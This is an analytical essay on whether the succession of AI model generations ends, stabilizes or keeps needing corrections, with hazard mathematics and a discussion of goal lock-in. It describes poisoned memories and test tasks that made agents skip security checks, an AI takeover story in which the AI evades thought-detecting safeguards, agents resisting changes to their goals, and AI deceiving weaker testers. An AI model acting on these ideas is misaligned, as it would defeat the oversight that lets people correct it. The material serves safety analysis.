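# Whether the sequence of AI model generations ever ends or stabilizes

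## What counts as a generation, and what would an end look like?

A company that develops large AI models trains one, releases it, learns how it misbehaves, adjusts it, and within months releases a newer model that may misbehave in new ways. AI safety researchers disagree about where this succession leads. It could stop. It could stabilize, with new models still arriving but their goals no longer needing to be fixed. Or it could keep producing new models and new problems for as long as anyone builds AI, perhaps faster once AI systems do most of the building. This matters because the overall chance of disaster approaches certainty if each new model carries the same small risk and the models never stop coming.

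Any answer depends on what one counts as a new model, and developers, regulators and researchers count differently.

### The basic terms

A *generation* here is a trained AI system that replaces an earlier one, either in public use or in building the next system. Its *successor* is the system that replaces it, whoever or whatever builds that system.

*Alignment* is the match between what a system aims at and what the people responsible for it intend. A skilled system can still be misaligned. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. After the researchers moved the coin, their trained agent still ran the level competently but often went straight past the coin. A *correction* is a change that developers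 make to a system after observing a failure of alignment. For example, they might retrain the CoinRun agent on levels with the coin in many places.

*Drift* is an unintended change in a system's goals or behaviour, over time or from one generation to the next. If people change what they want and the system changes with them, it has not drifted. Pu and colleagues base the distinction on authorization, so humans may revise the goals, but the system may not redefine success on its own.

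*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, traces the idea back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. He finds it unclear whether the term covers current practice, in which AI speeds up the making of new models but people still carry out some of the steps, or would cover a process in which people only supplied hardware and approved proposals. Conitzer joined a working group on the subject in October 2026, and its members soon realized that they had to be clearer about what they meant.

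Pu and colleagues offer a stricter test, which they write as two equations:

hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ, hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

Here t counts cycles of improvement. The policy h is the way the system does its tasks, which includes the model and any prompts, memory and tools. A is the learning process, which turns new experience E into a new policy. B is the set of choices that govern learning, such as which examples to train on. U is the procedure that revises those choices using feedback F, and it can also revise itself.

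If a coding agent keeps submitting patches without testing them, adding an instruction to run the tests changes h. Changing the rule that selects training examples, so that more of them show missed tests, changes B. If the agent then replaces its whole method of finding such rules, for example by searching over several candidates instead of adjusting a single rule, and uses the new method in later cycles, that changes U. Pu and colleagues call only this last change recursive self-improvement. Their definition allows human approval to remain part of the process.

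### Replacement, update and continual learning

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, a clear case of replacement. The company's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety testing, describes Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 and includes a separate alignment assessment of it.

An update changes a model that stays in service. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that on 28 May 2026 the company altered the writing style of GPT-5.5 Instant and kept the name. It retired two older models, o3 and GPT-4.5, the same day. An update can affect a model more than it appears to. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. It advised customers who rely on images to run their evaluations again. OpenAI also offers developers a name, "chat-latest",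 that points to the latest model in ChatGPT, and it regularly changes the model behind that name. Sometimes only the safeguards around a model change. Anthropic revised one set after first publishing a system card, and requests that trigger those safeguards now go to an Opus model instead.

Regulators have had to decide when an update becomes a new model, and under the EU's AI Act the answer can depend on who makes the update. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The original developer's later work on the model never produces a new one, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission treats a model as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run", in a passage quoted in PPC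 Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

That may be a reasonable way to assign legal duties, but it is too coarse for counting chances of misalignment, because even a small update can require a new correction. Pu and colleagues cite tests by Qi and colleagues in which a single pass of training on harmless data made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B comply with more harmful requests.

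A system that learns continually can change without a new launch. Suppose a company trains one model, never replaces it, and lets it learn from everything it does. In the notation above, t grows without limit and h can change at every step, but the number of generations stays at one. After ten years the system might share little with the original except its name, and there would have been no new launch to prompt anyone to test its alignment again.

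Partial versions of this already exist. In April and May 2026, Anthropic introduced a memory for its hosted agents and then "Dreams", a process that reads the stored memories together with records of past sessions, merges duplicates and replaces stale entries (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Both features change what the system has stored but not the model, though stored experience can still change how an agent behaves. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that Pu and colleagues review, the researchers varied a web agent's memories while keeping its weights (the numbers that training sets) fixed. Memories of ordinary completed tasks made the agent more likely to take unsafe actions, while memories of refusals made it less likely to do so but more likely to refuse legitimate requests. For such systems, it makes more sense to count accepted changes than model replacements.

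Public release is a poor boundary too, because a model that customers cannot use can still write code, training data or tests for the next one. Conitzer takes for granted that the companies run more capable AI internally, with fewer restrictions and far more resources. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 for invited organizations only, and released its first public model of that class, Claude Fable 5, 63 days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in that time the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to offering a version for everyone.

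A flaw can enter at that stage and persist in later versions. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that edits its own agents. Contaminated test tasks led it to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean tests. If the contaminated version had been an internal model, customers would have used only its successors. Unreleased models therefore count as generations if they help build later models.

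### One developer's releases, counted four ways

Anthropic dates every launch in its release notes. From Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24 February 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the company launched or announced Claude models on 19 different dates. The 18 intervals between those dates total 623 days, an average of just under 35 days each.

| What counts as a new generation | Number | Period | Average interval |
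| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every launch date, restricted models included | 19 | 24 Feb 2025 to 9 Nov 2026 | 35 days |
| Models in the Opus line only | 8 | 22 May 2025 to 22 Sep 2026 | 70 days |
| First model of each whole or half number (4, 4.5, 5, 5.5) | 4 | 22 May 2025 to 22 Sep 2026 | 163 days |
| First model of each whole number (4, 5) | 2 | 22 May 2025 to 9 Jun 2026 | 383 days |

The answers differ by a factor of eleven, and each rule has some support. Counting whole numbers matches ordinary usage. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* places both models in the "fifth Claude generation". The two share one base model and differ in their safeguards, so counting names would overstate the number of systems. However, the whole-number average rests on a single interval, so it deserves little trust. Counting half numbers follows the company's own usage, since Anthropic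 (2026) introduced Sonnet 5.5 as the second model in its "Claude 5.5 family".

The choice of rule also affects how fast the sequence seems to be speeding up. Across all launches, the average interval fell from 55 days up to 24 November 2025 to 27 days afterwards, partly because the Mythos and Fable product lines were added in 2026. Within the Opus line, the average still fell from 86 days over the first three intervals to 57 over the last four, though seven intervals is a small sample.

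An estimate such as "one new correction per generation" therefore means little without a rule for what counts as a generation. It means ten to eleven corrections a year if every launch counts, and about one a year if only whole-number versions do. Counting every launch is the more cautious choice for safety, although launches that share a base model probably share many of their faults and so are not independent trials.

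### Five ways the sequence could go

Let cₙ be the expected number of corrections that generation n needs. It has to be an expected number because it can be a fraction, while actual corrections come in whole numbers. A value of one quarter means that about one generation in four needs a correction.

- Termination: nobody builds a further generation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they call for an international halt to the development of more capable AI.
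- Stabilization: change may continue, but from some generation onward cₙ is zero. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of goals for millions of years or longer.
- An endless sequence with a shrinking need for correction: cₙ falls toward zero without reaching it. Paul Christiano has argued for a mechanism of this kind, in which a system that accepts correction well enough also helps people to make it and its successors easier to correct.
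- An endless sequence with a persistent need: cₙ does not fall toward zero. Pu and colleagues argue for being prepared for this, since they hold that guarantees established for one improvement procedure need checking again once the procedure changes.
- An end through catastrophe: people lose the ability to correct AI systems, or to build them. Conitzer recounts a story by Yudkowsky and Soares in which an AI system comes to think in something like a different language, so that safeguards designed to detect bad thoughts miss them, and the system takes over.

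The boundaries between these outcomes are less clear than the list suggests. Termination does not make the last system safe, because people may use it for decades, and if it learns continually, it can keep drifting without a successor. Catastrophe might end human correction without ending the sequence of models, since AI systems could keep building successors after people lost control.

### Halted releases, flat capability and finished alignment work

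A developer can stop releasing models but keep training them, using each one to help build the next. Outsiders would see a pause even though the internal sequence continued. A visible interruption may also affect only some of a company's models. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 on 30 June, the day before it restored access to the other two.

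A plateau in capability would not stop new models either. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expects closed loops of self-improvement to converge on the same few ideas, and compares them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Even if that is right, developers would still have reasons to train replacements that are cheaper, faster or better suited to a particular job. Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on the market, and sold Opus 5 at half the price. The company still had to assess the new model's alignment, and found no new concerning properties.

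Alignment work could end while capability kept rising, if stabilization came early. It could also end because a developer stopped looking for failures. Corrections follow observed failures, so that developer would stop making corrections, and its record would resemble that of a developer whose models no longer needed any. People might also hand the work over to AI. Conitzer reports that automating alignment research is a popular idea among safety-minded people in and around the leading companies. If they automated it fully, Conitzer argues, building the system that takes over the research would be the last alignment work humans do. Conitzer doubts that people could do this well without a clearer idea of the scenarios that worry them. The need for corrections might continue long after that, with AI systems deciding what to correct.

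## Why does it matter whether the generations are finite in number?

If people eventually stop building AI models, the total number of corrections those models need is finite, and so is the sum of their chances of catastrophe. If the sequence never ends, either total could be infinite. The difference matters much more for catastrophes than for corrections, because a society can keep correcting failures it survives for a very long time, but it can't repair an irreversible catastrophe.

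### How many corrections could a sequence need?

The halving algorithm, a simple method from learning theory, shows how a system could need only a limited number of corrections however long it runs. Suppose an office assistant has to respect ten yes-or-no preferences that nobody has told it about, such as whether it may delete old files without asking, write to customers, or spend money. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, each called a hypothesis, and one of them is right.

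When a case comes up, the assistant works out which action would be right under each remaining hypothesis and follows the majority. If that action is wrong, somebody corrects the assistant, and it discards every hypothesis under which the action would have been right. Each mistake removes at least half of the list, so after M mistakes at most 1,024/2ᴹ hypotheses remain. The right hypothesis is never discarded, so at least one always remains, and M can be at most 10. With N hypotheses, the limit is log₂ N mistakes.

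This limit grows slowly with the number of hypotheses. With a billion hypotheses, the assistant can make at most 29 mistakes. The limit holds for any number of cases in any order, but it doesn't determine when the mistakes happen. The assistant could make nine mistakes in its first week and the tenth after a million correct decisions, if one of the ten questions rarely comes up. A long run without mistakes therefore doesn't prove that the last correction has happened.

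The assistant's correction budget, the largest number of corrections it may need before it stops failing, is ten. The proof relies on conditions that real AI systems may not meet. The right hypothesis has to be on the list, people have to notice every mistake and describe it correctly, and each correction has to work as intended. A single wrong correction can remove the right hypothesis, and then the limit no longer holds. Current models also don't keep an explicit list of hypotheses, so the example shows how a budget could be finite but doesn't estimate the budget of any actual model.

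Now suppose that developers keep replacing the assistant, and that each replacement serves a new office whose preferences are unrelated to the last one's. In the worst case, each new assistant gets each of the ten questions wrong once, so the limit over G generations is 10G corrections, or 500 for fifty generations. If every preference is equally likely to be yes or no, and every question comes up, the expected number is five per generation.

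The limit on corrections is lower when each office's preferences are related to the previous office's. Suppose each office differs from the one before in at most one of the ten answers. Given the previous office's preferences, there are then only 11 possibilities for the next: no change, or a change in one of the ten. Fifty generations have 1,024 × 11⁴⁹ possible histories. The assistants can run the halving algorithm over whole histories, which lowers the limit from 500 to 179, because log₂ of the number of histories is about 179.5. The limit still rises by about 3.5 with each further generation. It stays finite over an endless sequence only if the preferences eventually stop changing. If they change at most K times in all, and the developers know when each change happens, the assistants need at most 10(K + 1) corrections, however many generations there are.

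That holds only if each successor inherits what its predecessor learned. If developers train every new assistant from the full list of 1,024, each generation could need ten corrections forever, even if the target never changes.

Each generation that needs correcting adds at least one correction to the total. If the sequence never ends, a finite total is therefore the same thing as stabilization, meaning that after some generation, no later one needs correcting.

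The expected need cₙ, by contrast, can shrink forever without reaching zero. Whether corrections ever stop then depends on how fast it shrinks. Suppose each generation needs at most one correction, with probability cₙ, independently of the others. If cₙ = 1/n², the expected total is about 1.6, and with probability one the corrections eventually stop. If cₙ = 1/n, they become rarer but with probability one never stop. The expected number is about 5 in the first 100 generations and 14 in the first million.

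### When small hazards add up

A generation's hazard is the probability that it causes an irreversible catastrophe, given that none has happened before it. Write pₖ for the hazard of generation k. The probability of getting through the first n generations safely is

Sₙ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ)

The formula doesn't assume that the generations fail independently, because each pₖ already takes into account that everyone survived up to that point.

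Each factor is below one whenever there is any risk, so the product can only fall. If every pₖ is less than one, the product stays above some positive number forever if and only if the hazards are summable, meaning that p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. Since 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ, the chance of survival is at most e raised to minus the total hazard, which goes to zero if the total grows without limit. Now suppose the total is finite. From some generation onward, the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe after that point is at most their sum, so the chance of survival from there on is at least one half. Only finitely many generations come before it, each with a positive chance of survival, so the whole product stays above a positive number.

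Here are three sequences that all start with a hazard of 1%.

| Hazard of generation k | Survival after 100 | After 1,000 | After 1,000,000 | For ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 (constant) | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.01/k | 94.9% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 0 |
| 0.01/k² | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

A constant hazard of 1% per generation gives the sequence a half-life of about 69 generations. This is also the median remaining lifespan from any starting time, so after 69 safe generations, the chance of surviving another 69 would still be about one half. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* applies the same mathematics to single tasks, where an AI agent may fail at any of a series of steps, and compares it to radioactive decay.

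At Anthropic's recent average of one launch every 35 days, 69 generations would take about six and a half years. If only whole-number versions count as generations, 69 would take about 72 years. The hazard per generation has to change with the unit, so the coarser count isn't safer. If a whole-number version has a 1% hazard and covers eleven launches of equal risk, each launch has a hazard of about 0.09%.

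If generation k carries a hazard of 0.01/k, the hazards add up to infinity, so catastrophe is certain in the limit. But the probability of survival would not fall to 50% until about 7 × 10²⁹ generations had passed. At one generation per second, that would take more than a trillion times the present age of the universe. A finite total can be much worse in practice. If the first generation carries a hazard of 50% and all later ones carry none, the total is only 0.5, but half of the possible futures end in catastrophe.

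Whether the total hazard is finite determines what happens in the limit, but anyone planning for the next century needs the total over the generations in that century. Suppose people set a risk budget of 5%, the total probability of catastrophe they will accept. If they expect 100 generations and divide the budget equally, each may carry a hazard of 0.05%. With a million generations, each share is 0.000005%. Equal shares are impossible in an endless sequence, because the sum of any fixed share above zero eventually exceeds the budget. The shares would have to shrink. For example, if generation k carries a hazard of 0.01/k², the hazards total about 1.6%. Statisticians have worked out how to divide an error budget over endless tests in this way.

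People could learn little from the record about which of these sequences they were in. The chance of 100 generations without catastrophe is 37% if the hazard is constant, 95% if it falls as 0.01/k, and 98% if it falls as 0.01/k². A clean record of that length would be modest evidence against the constant hazard but would barely help distinguish the other two, even though catastrophe is eventually certain under 0.01/k and the chance of lasting safety is 98.4% under 0.01/k². People would have to rely on arguments about why hazards should fall.

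### A billion self-modifications

Members of the forum LessWrong argued over this question in 2013. Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) introduced a draft paper on AI systems that approve the construction of highly similar successors with similar goals. The post explained that the researchers wanted something like mathematical proof because the total chance of catastrophe "should not have a significant conditionally independent component on each self-modification". They were not seeking absolute safety.

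The discussion involved a billion self-modifications. If each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of critical failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. To keep that chance near 1%, the risk per modification could be no more than about one in 100 billion. No realistic set of test problems could establish a risk that low, and Yudkowsky regarded average scores on test problems as unsuitable for approving changes that could alter how a system represents its own goals.

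Proofs are different because they share their main source of error, the axioms. If the axioms are true and the proofs are valid, the billionth proof is as safe as the first. If the proofs are valid but an axiom is false, that one mistake causes all the errors. Yudkowsky limited the argument to certain kinds of self-modification at certain stages, inside the highly predictable environment of a computer chip, and acknowledged that the paper was very far from describing how a realistic AI would work.

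One commenter replied that the chances of failure don't need to be negligible at every step. If they are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, their total never exceeds about 1.1%, however many steps there are. Another asked why they would fall like that if the failures were statistically independent. This commenter allowed that it could happen in principle, if the modifications were far apart in time and humanity or less capable AIs solved many problems for the system in between. But the commenter found that much help and that much time implausible, and thought it absurd that anyone could know them well enough to assign such probabilities. The answer was an analogy with China's economy, which stagnated for a long time and then came much closer to growing continually. An AI's goals might likewise become more stable over time.

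The arithmetic in the reply is right, and hazards can shrink from one generation to the next even if they are independent. But the important question is what would make real hazards shrink, and a list of shrinking numbers doesn't show that. The analogy with China is weak support because many people have a reason to keep economic growth going, while an AI whose goals have changed slightly may have no reason to change them back.

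LessWrong users had a similar dispute in another discussion. One objected that a bug missed by the original designers need not survive a billion modifications, since the fourth or the tenth generation might fix it. Another answered that a bug in the part of the system that judges modifications could make it misidentify bugs and so add more of them. A further reply distinguished competence from goals. Errors that make a system worse at planning may get corrected because they interfere with whatever the system is trying to do. It's harder to see why corrections would lead the system back to one particular goal instead of another it could pursue just as well.

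According to that discussion, hazards might fall because a system could use its growing computing power to check each modification more carefully. But the same commenter noted that the system might instead accept a one-in-ten-billion chance of changed values each time, to save computing resources. The chance of failure would then be about 10% over a billion modifications, about 50% over seven billion, and 100% over an endless number.

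In the 2013 exchange, another participant suggested replacing proof with a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The commenter Benja spelled out a version that gives the AI a quality score between 0 and 1 and accepts a modification only if the expected score afterwards is at least as high as the current score. A score of 0 means catastrophe and is permanent. The score can't exceed 1, so the chance that it is still above 0 at any later time is at least its expected value, which is at least today's score. A system that starts at 0.90 therefore has at least a 90% chance of never reaching catastrophe, even if every modification involves some risk.

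This works because the rule permits a risk only if it could raise the score, and the score can rise only so far. Suppose a modification raises the score from 0.90 to 0.91 if it succeeds and drops it to 0 if it fails. The rule permits it only if the chance of success is at least 0.90/0.91, or 98.9%. The next step, to 0.92, needs at least 0.91/0.92. Ten such steps bring the score to 1, and even if each has the smallest permitted chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.90. After that the rule permits no risk, because the score can't rise any further.

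Benja thought this mostly restated the problem, because nobody had said what the quality score would measure or how to make a real system obey the rule. Another commenter asked where the basic statistical guarantees would come from, since test results carry over only if future conditions resemble the tests, and a self-modifying system keeps meeting new conditions. The participant who had proposed martingales replied that some statistical tests don't need that assumption, and that even a restatement can suggest useful rules, such as accepting a risk only when it should yield information that reduces later risks. Both sides seem to have a point, because the rule does limit the total risk, but only for someone who can already measure how close a system is to catastrophe.

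### Risks with a shared cause

If generations share a cause of failure, for example because their proofs rely on the same axioms, their risks don't accumulate as separate risks would.

Suppose every generation has the same hazard, but nobody knows what it is, and every value between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. For a particular hazard p, the chance of surviving n generations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging that over all values of p gives

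Sₙ = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

The chance of surviving 100 generations is 1/101, or about 1%. The average hazard is 50%, but if the hazard were known to be 50%, the chance would be only about one in 10³⁰. Most of the 1% comes from the possibility that the unknown hazard is very small.

In this example the hazard appears to fall even though nobody has made anything safer, because each survival is evidence that the hazard is small. Given survival so far, the chance that generation n causes a catastrophe is 1/(n + 1), so it is 1/2 for the first generation, 1/3 for the second and 1/101 for the hundredth. Past survival now improves the forecast, and after 69 safe generations the median number still to come is 70. But the sum of these estimated hazards grows without limit, so the probability of surviving them all still goes to zero.

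Lasting safety requires some real chance that the hazards across all generations have a finite total. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a design is sound and all its successors are perfectly safe, and a 10% chance that it contains a flaw which gives every generation a 1% hazard. The chance of surviving 100 generations is 93.7%, and it never falls below 90% however many generations follow. Averaged over the two possibilities, the first generation's hazard is 0.1%. If each generation instead had an independent 0.1% hazard, the chance of survival would be similar at first, at 90.5% after 100 generations, but it would fall to 36.8% after 1,000 and approach zero as the generations continued.

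A LessWrong commenter added that clean generations are good evidence against flaws that often cause catastrophes, but poor evidence against flaws that rarely do. Suppose the initial chance of a flaw is again 10%. If the flaw would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in each generation, ten clean generations reduce its probability to about 0.01%. If that chance were 1%, ten clean generations would reduce its probability only to about 9%, and a hundred would reduce it to about 4%.

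A shared cause helps over a long sequence because all the risk depends on a single question, such as whether the axioms are true. But a bad answer affects every generation that relies on it, and developers may not find out until late.

### Endings that come at an unknown time

Hazards don't need to fall at all if the sequence is likely to end. Suppose each generation carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and, if it avoids that, a 5% chance of bringing permanent safe stability. In any one generation the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the chance of stability is 0.99 × 5% = 4.95%, and the remaining 94.05% is the chance that the sequence goes on. Every later generation faces the same odds, so the probability that stability comes first is

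0.0495 / (0.01 + 0.0495) ≈ 83%

Catastrophe comes first in the other 17% of cases. The total risk stays finite even though the hazard is 1% in every generation, because the chance of reaching generation k shrinks by about 6% with each step and the average sequence lasts only about 17 generations. An endless series of 1% hazards would have an infinite sum.

The ratio between the two chances matters most. If the chance of stability is 20% per generation, the probability that stability comes first is 95%. At 1% per generation, that probability is about 50%, and at 0.1% it is 9%. Halving the hazard raises the 83% to about 91%, and so does doubling the chance of stability. Work that brings forward a safe end can therefore help as much as work that makes each generation safer.

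The result depends heavily on the assumption that the 5% chance never fades. If it lasts for 20 generations and then disappears, perhaps because the approach that might have produced stability fails, the probability of a safe end falls from 83% to 59%. All the remaining futures lead to catastrophe if the hazard stays at 1% and the sequence continues. The result also assumes that every apparently safe ending is actually safe. If one in five fixed the wrong goals in place, the 83% would fall to 67%. Finally, the calculation assumes that a permanent stable state is possible.

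### When a steady rate of failure is acceptable

Many failures do no lasting damage. For example, OpenAI fixed the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in three days. If the generations never ended and each had a bug like that, there would be infinitely many bugs, but life could go on much as before. For failures of this kind, people can reasonably ask for a limit on the number of failures or the amount of damage per year.

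This requires people to notice each failure, undo its effects before they build up, and keep pace with new ones. Suppose that each generation brings five failures and that developers can repair 60 a year. With a new generation every 35 days, about 52 failures arrive each year, which the developers can handle. If the interval between generations halves, about 104 arrive each year and the backlog grows by about 44 every year, even though each generation still brings only five. When generations speed up, failures therefore have to be limited over a period of time, not just per generation.

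Limiting the rate of failures per generation is also not enough if an ordinary failure occasionally becomes irreversible. Suppose one failure in 1,000 does, for example because an AI system takes an irreversible action before anyone notices the fault. Five failures per generation then create about a 0.5% chance of catastrophe in each generation, so the chance of having avoided one halves about every 139 generations. If the expected number of failures in generation k were instead 5/k², the total over an endless sequence would be about eight, and the chance that any of them became a catastrophe would stay below 1%.

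## Could an AI system keep its goals fixed permanently?

The chance of a safe ending calculated above assumes that a permanent stable state is possible. Some researchers think it is, because an advanced AI system may have its own reasons to protect its goals, and because people could use AI to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. The goals of successive AI models could then stop changing, though these might not be the right goals.

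### Why an agent would protect its goals

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, considers a system that can rewrite its own software. The system has a strong reason to look for a faster algorithm, because it would help with everything the system did afterwards. But a rewrite that subtly changed its goals might make it behave badly, by the standards of its present goals, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it now cares about, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

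In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. An agent with utility function U that is deciding whether to adopt another function V compares

E[U | keep U] with E[U | switch to V]

where E stands for the expected value. U appears on both sides because it is the function the agent has when it decides. The book-burning goal would count every burnt book as a success, but those successes carry no weight in the decision. If pursuing V would achieve less of U, the agent keeps U.

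*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's preservation of its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. The agent will still revise its intermediate goals as it learns. Bostrom considered goal-content integrity even more fundamental than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect one particular copy as long as something with the same goals carries on. Such an agent might welcome being replaced by a more capable successor if it trusted the successor to share its goals.

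Both authors allowed exceptions. If part of a utility function takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter, the agent may delete it. An agent may also adopt a new goal to influence others. For example, if it came to value keeping promises for their own sake, and could show this, others would be more willing to make deals with it. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with a harsher version, in which an agent deters attackers by coming to value revenge even when taking it harms the agent. These last two exceptions arise only when an agent deals with others, so an agent without rivals would have fewer reasons to change.

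Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal never neglects the means to a goal it still has, because the dropped goal is no longer its own. The objection weakens the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals. But an agent that compares futures by its present goal, as in the formula above, will still avoid changing that goal. Whether AI systems will plan this way depends on how people build and train them.

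An agent could also try to keep its goals and fail, because hardware errors corrupted them or because something it learned changed them.

### Storing a goal without errors

The most detailed plan for preventing such failures is in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote in 2022. Lock-in means that an important feature of the future has become very unlikely to change. The plan requires AI no more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

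Some goals are too complex to write down as rules. People can still read the Bible, but they can't ask the people who wrote it about a dilemma raised by a new technology. A digital mind could answer such questions. Its makers could discuss difficult cases with it at length until it understood what they meant by, say, democracy, and then store it. If scientists learned to copy human brains into software, the founders of an institution could store their own minds.

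Digital error correction would keep the stored data intact. In its simplest form, several machines carry out each step of a computation and pass on the most common answer. Suppose each machine gets a step wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, which is far worse than real hardware. With three machines, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The error rate falls to about 0.001% with five machines and 0.00003% with seven, dropping by a factor of roughly 30 with each pair added.

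Now suppose the computation has w steps. The chance that at least one goes wrong is at most w times the chance for a single step, so longer computations need more reliable steps. But the chance of an error at each step falls exponentially with the number of machines, so that number only has to grow in proportion to log w, and the total work in proportion to w log w. In the example, 11 machines keep the total chance of an error below 1% for a million steps, 15 for a billion and 19 for a trillion, assuming the votes are counted correctly.

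Any fixed number of machines would eventually make an error in an endless computation, just as a constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. But for stored data, the institution could keep the total chance of error below 1% forever by adding machines. It would be enough to hold the chance of an error at step t to at most 0.005/t², and the number of machines needed for that grows only with the logarithm of t.

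The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor hitting the building could destroy many bits at once. Finnveden and colleagues propose keeping copies in many places and replacing any that are lost, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Finnveden has acknowledged that storing 25 bits for every bit would be a heavy burden for all of a civilization's data. The burden would be small for a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

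### Keeping working systems close to the original

A perfectly stored goal has no effect unless other AI systems act on it, and those systems have to learn about the world as they work. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to stop that learning from changing the systems' goals.

For tasks that need little memory of earlier work, the institution can keep resetting the AI to a state that has passed extensive tests. Research needs longer trains of thought, so a researcher AI could work for a long time while copies that had spent much less time on the subject approved or rejected each new idea. For the most important decisions, the institution could restart several copies of the original mind and give each a different summary of the evidence, with the arguments in a different order. If their conclusions depended on the order, something other than the original goal would be influencing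 them.

Majority votes can also remove random drift. If each of five systems has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most have drifted is about 0.9%. But if a single persuasive argument would change all five, the chance stays at 10%.

Testing can also miss an AI system that behaves badly only when it receives an input the testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising the system whenever such an input appears, or examining its internal computations for signs of a hidden intention. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to fund the work could eventually make AI transparent enough for such an examination.

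An AI system that is more capable than its testers could deceive them. The institution could avoid this by never improving its AI, which would end the sequence of generations. It could also improve its AI in small steps, using many weaker but faster testers to check each slightly more capable system. Finnveden and colleagues only hope that this second method would work, so their case is stronger for a society that stops improving its AI than for one that continues.

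### An institution without rivals

States have usually collapsed for reasons that have little to do with stored information. Hitler's planned "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries defeated it. Other regimes have ended because a leader died and the successor had different ideas, or because soldiers joined a rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a world government run by AI would face none of these problems, because it would have no foreign enemies and its officials and soldiers would neither age nor rebel. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, so ageing may matter less than people expect.

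New technology has also changed what societies value. Farming brought people into larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy. This source of change would disappear at technological maturity, when a civilization has invented all major technologies. Presumably nobody could build a more capable AI model after that, though people might still replace or retrain the models they had.

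Finnveden and colleagues consider a dominant institution that is trying to stay in control. It has uncontested economic and military power and can make as many reliably aligned AI agents as it needs. Somebody outside the institution might still invent something that threatened it, so it could assign an AI to watch each person. They estimate that in 2022, $10 an hour rented about as much computing power as a human brain uses, or more. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost about $880. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough, as long as nobody could build weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or leave for uncontrolled parts of space. The institution might also have to ban AI systems better than its own.

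They are most uncertain about computer security, because a single hack could do worldwide damage if one institution ran everything. They also make an exception for alien civilizations, which might be just as powerful, but they don't expect contact for billions of years.

### How confident should anyone be?

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident in some parts of the argument than in others.

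| Claim | Their stated confidence |
| --- | --- |
| Digital storage can preserve complex goals | The argument seems solid |
| A dominant institution can prevent disruption | The argument seems solid, with an exception for aliens |
| People can solve the version of alignment that lock-in needs | Likely, given enough time and investment |
| An institution can practically eliminate internal drift it doesn't want | More likely than not |
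| A civilization can stay stable on Earth for millions of years | Especially confident |
| A society can stay stable for a trillion years | More likely than not, aliens aside; at least 20% as a figure that the arguments robustly support |

The 20% is the probability that such a society is possible, not that anyone will build one. Lock-in first requires solving alignment, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that an easier version of the problem is enough, since human-level AI would suffice and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods without losing to a competitor. They judge this version solvable but don't show how to solve it. They expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge if people fail to solve it.

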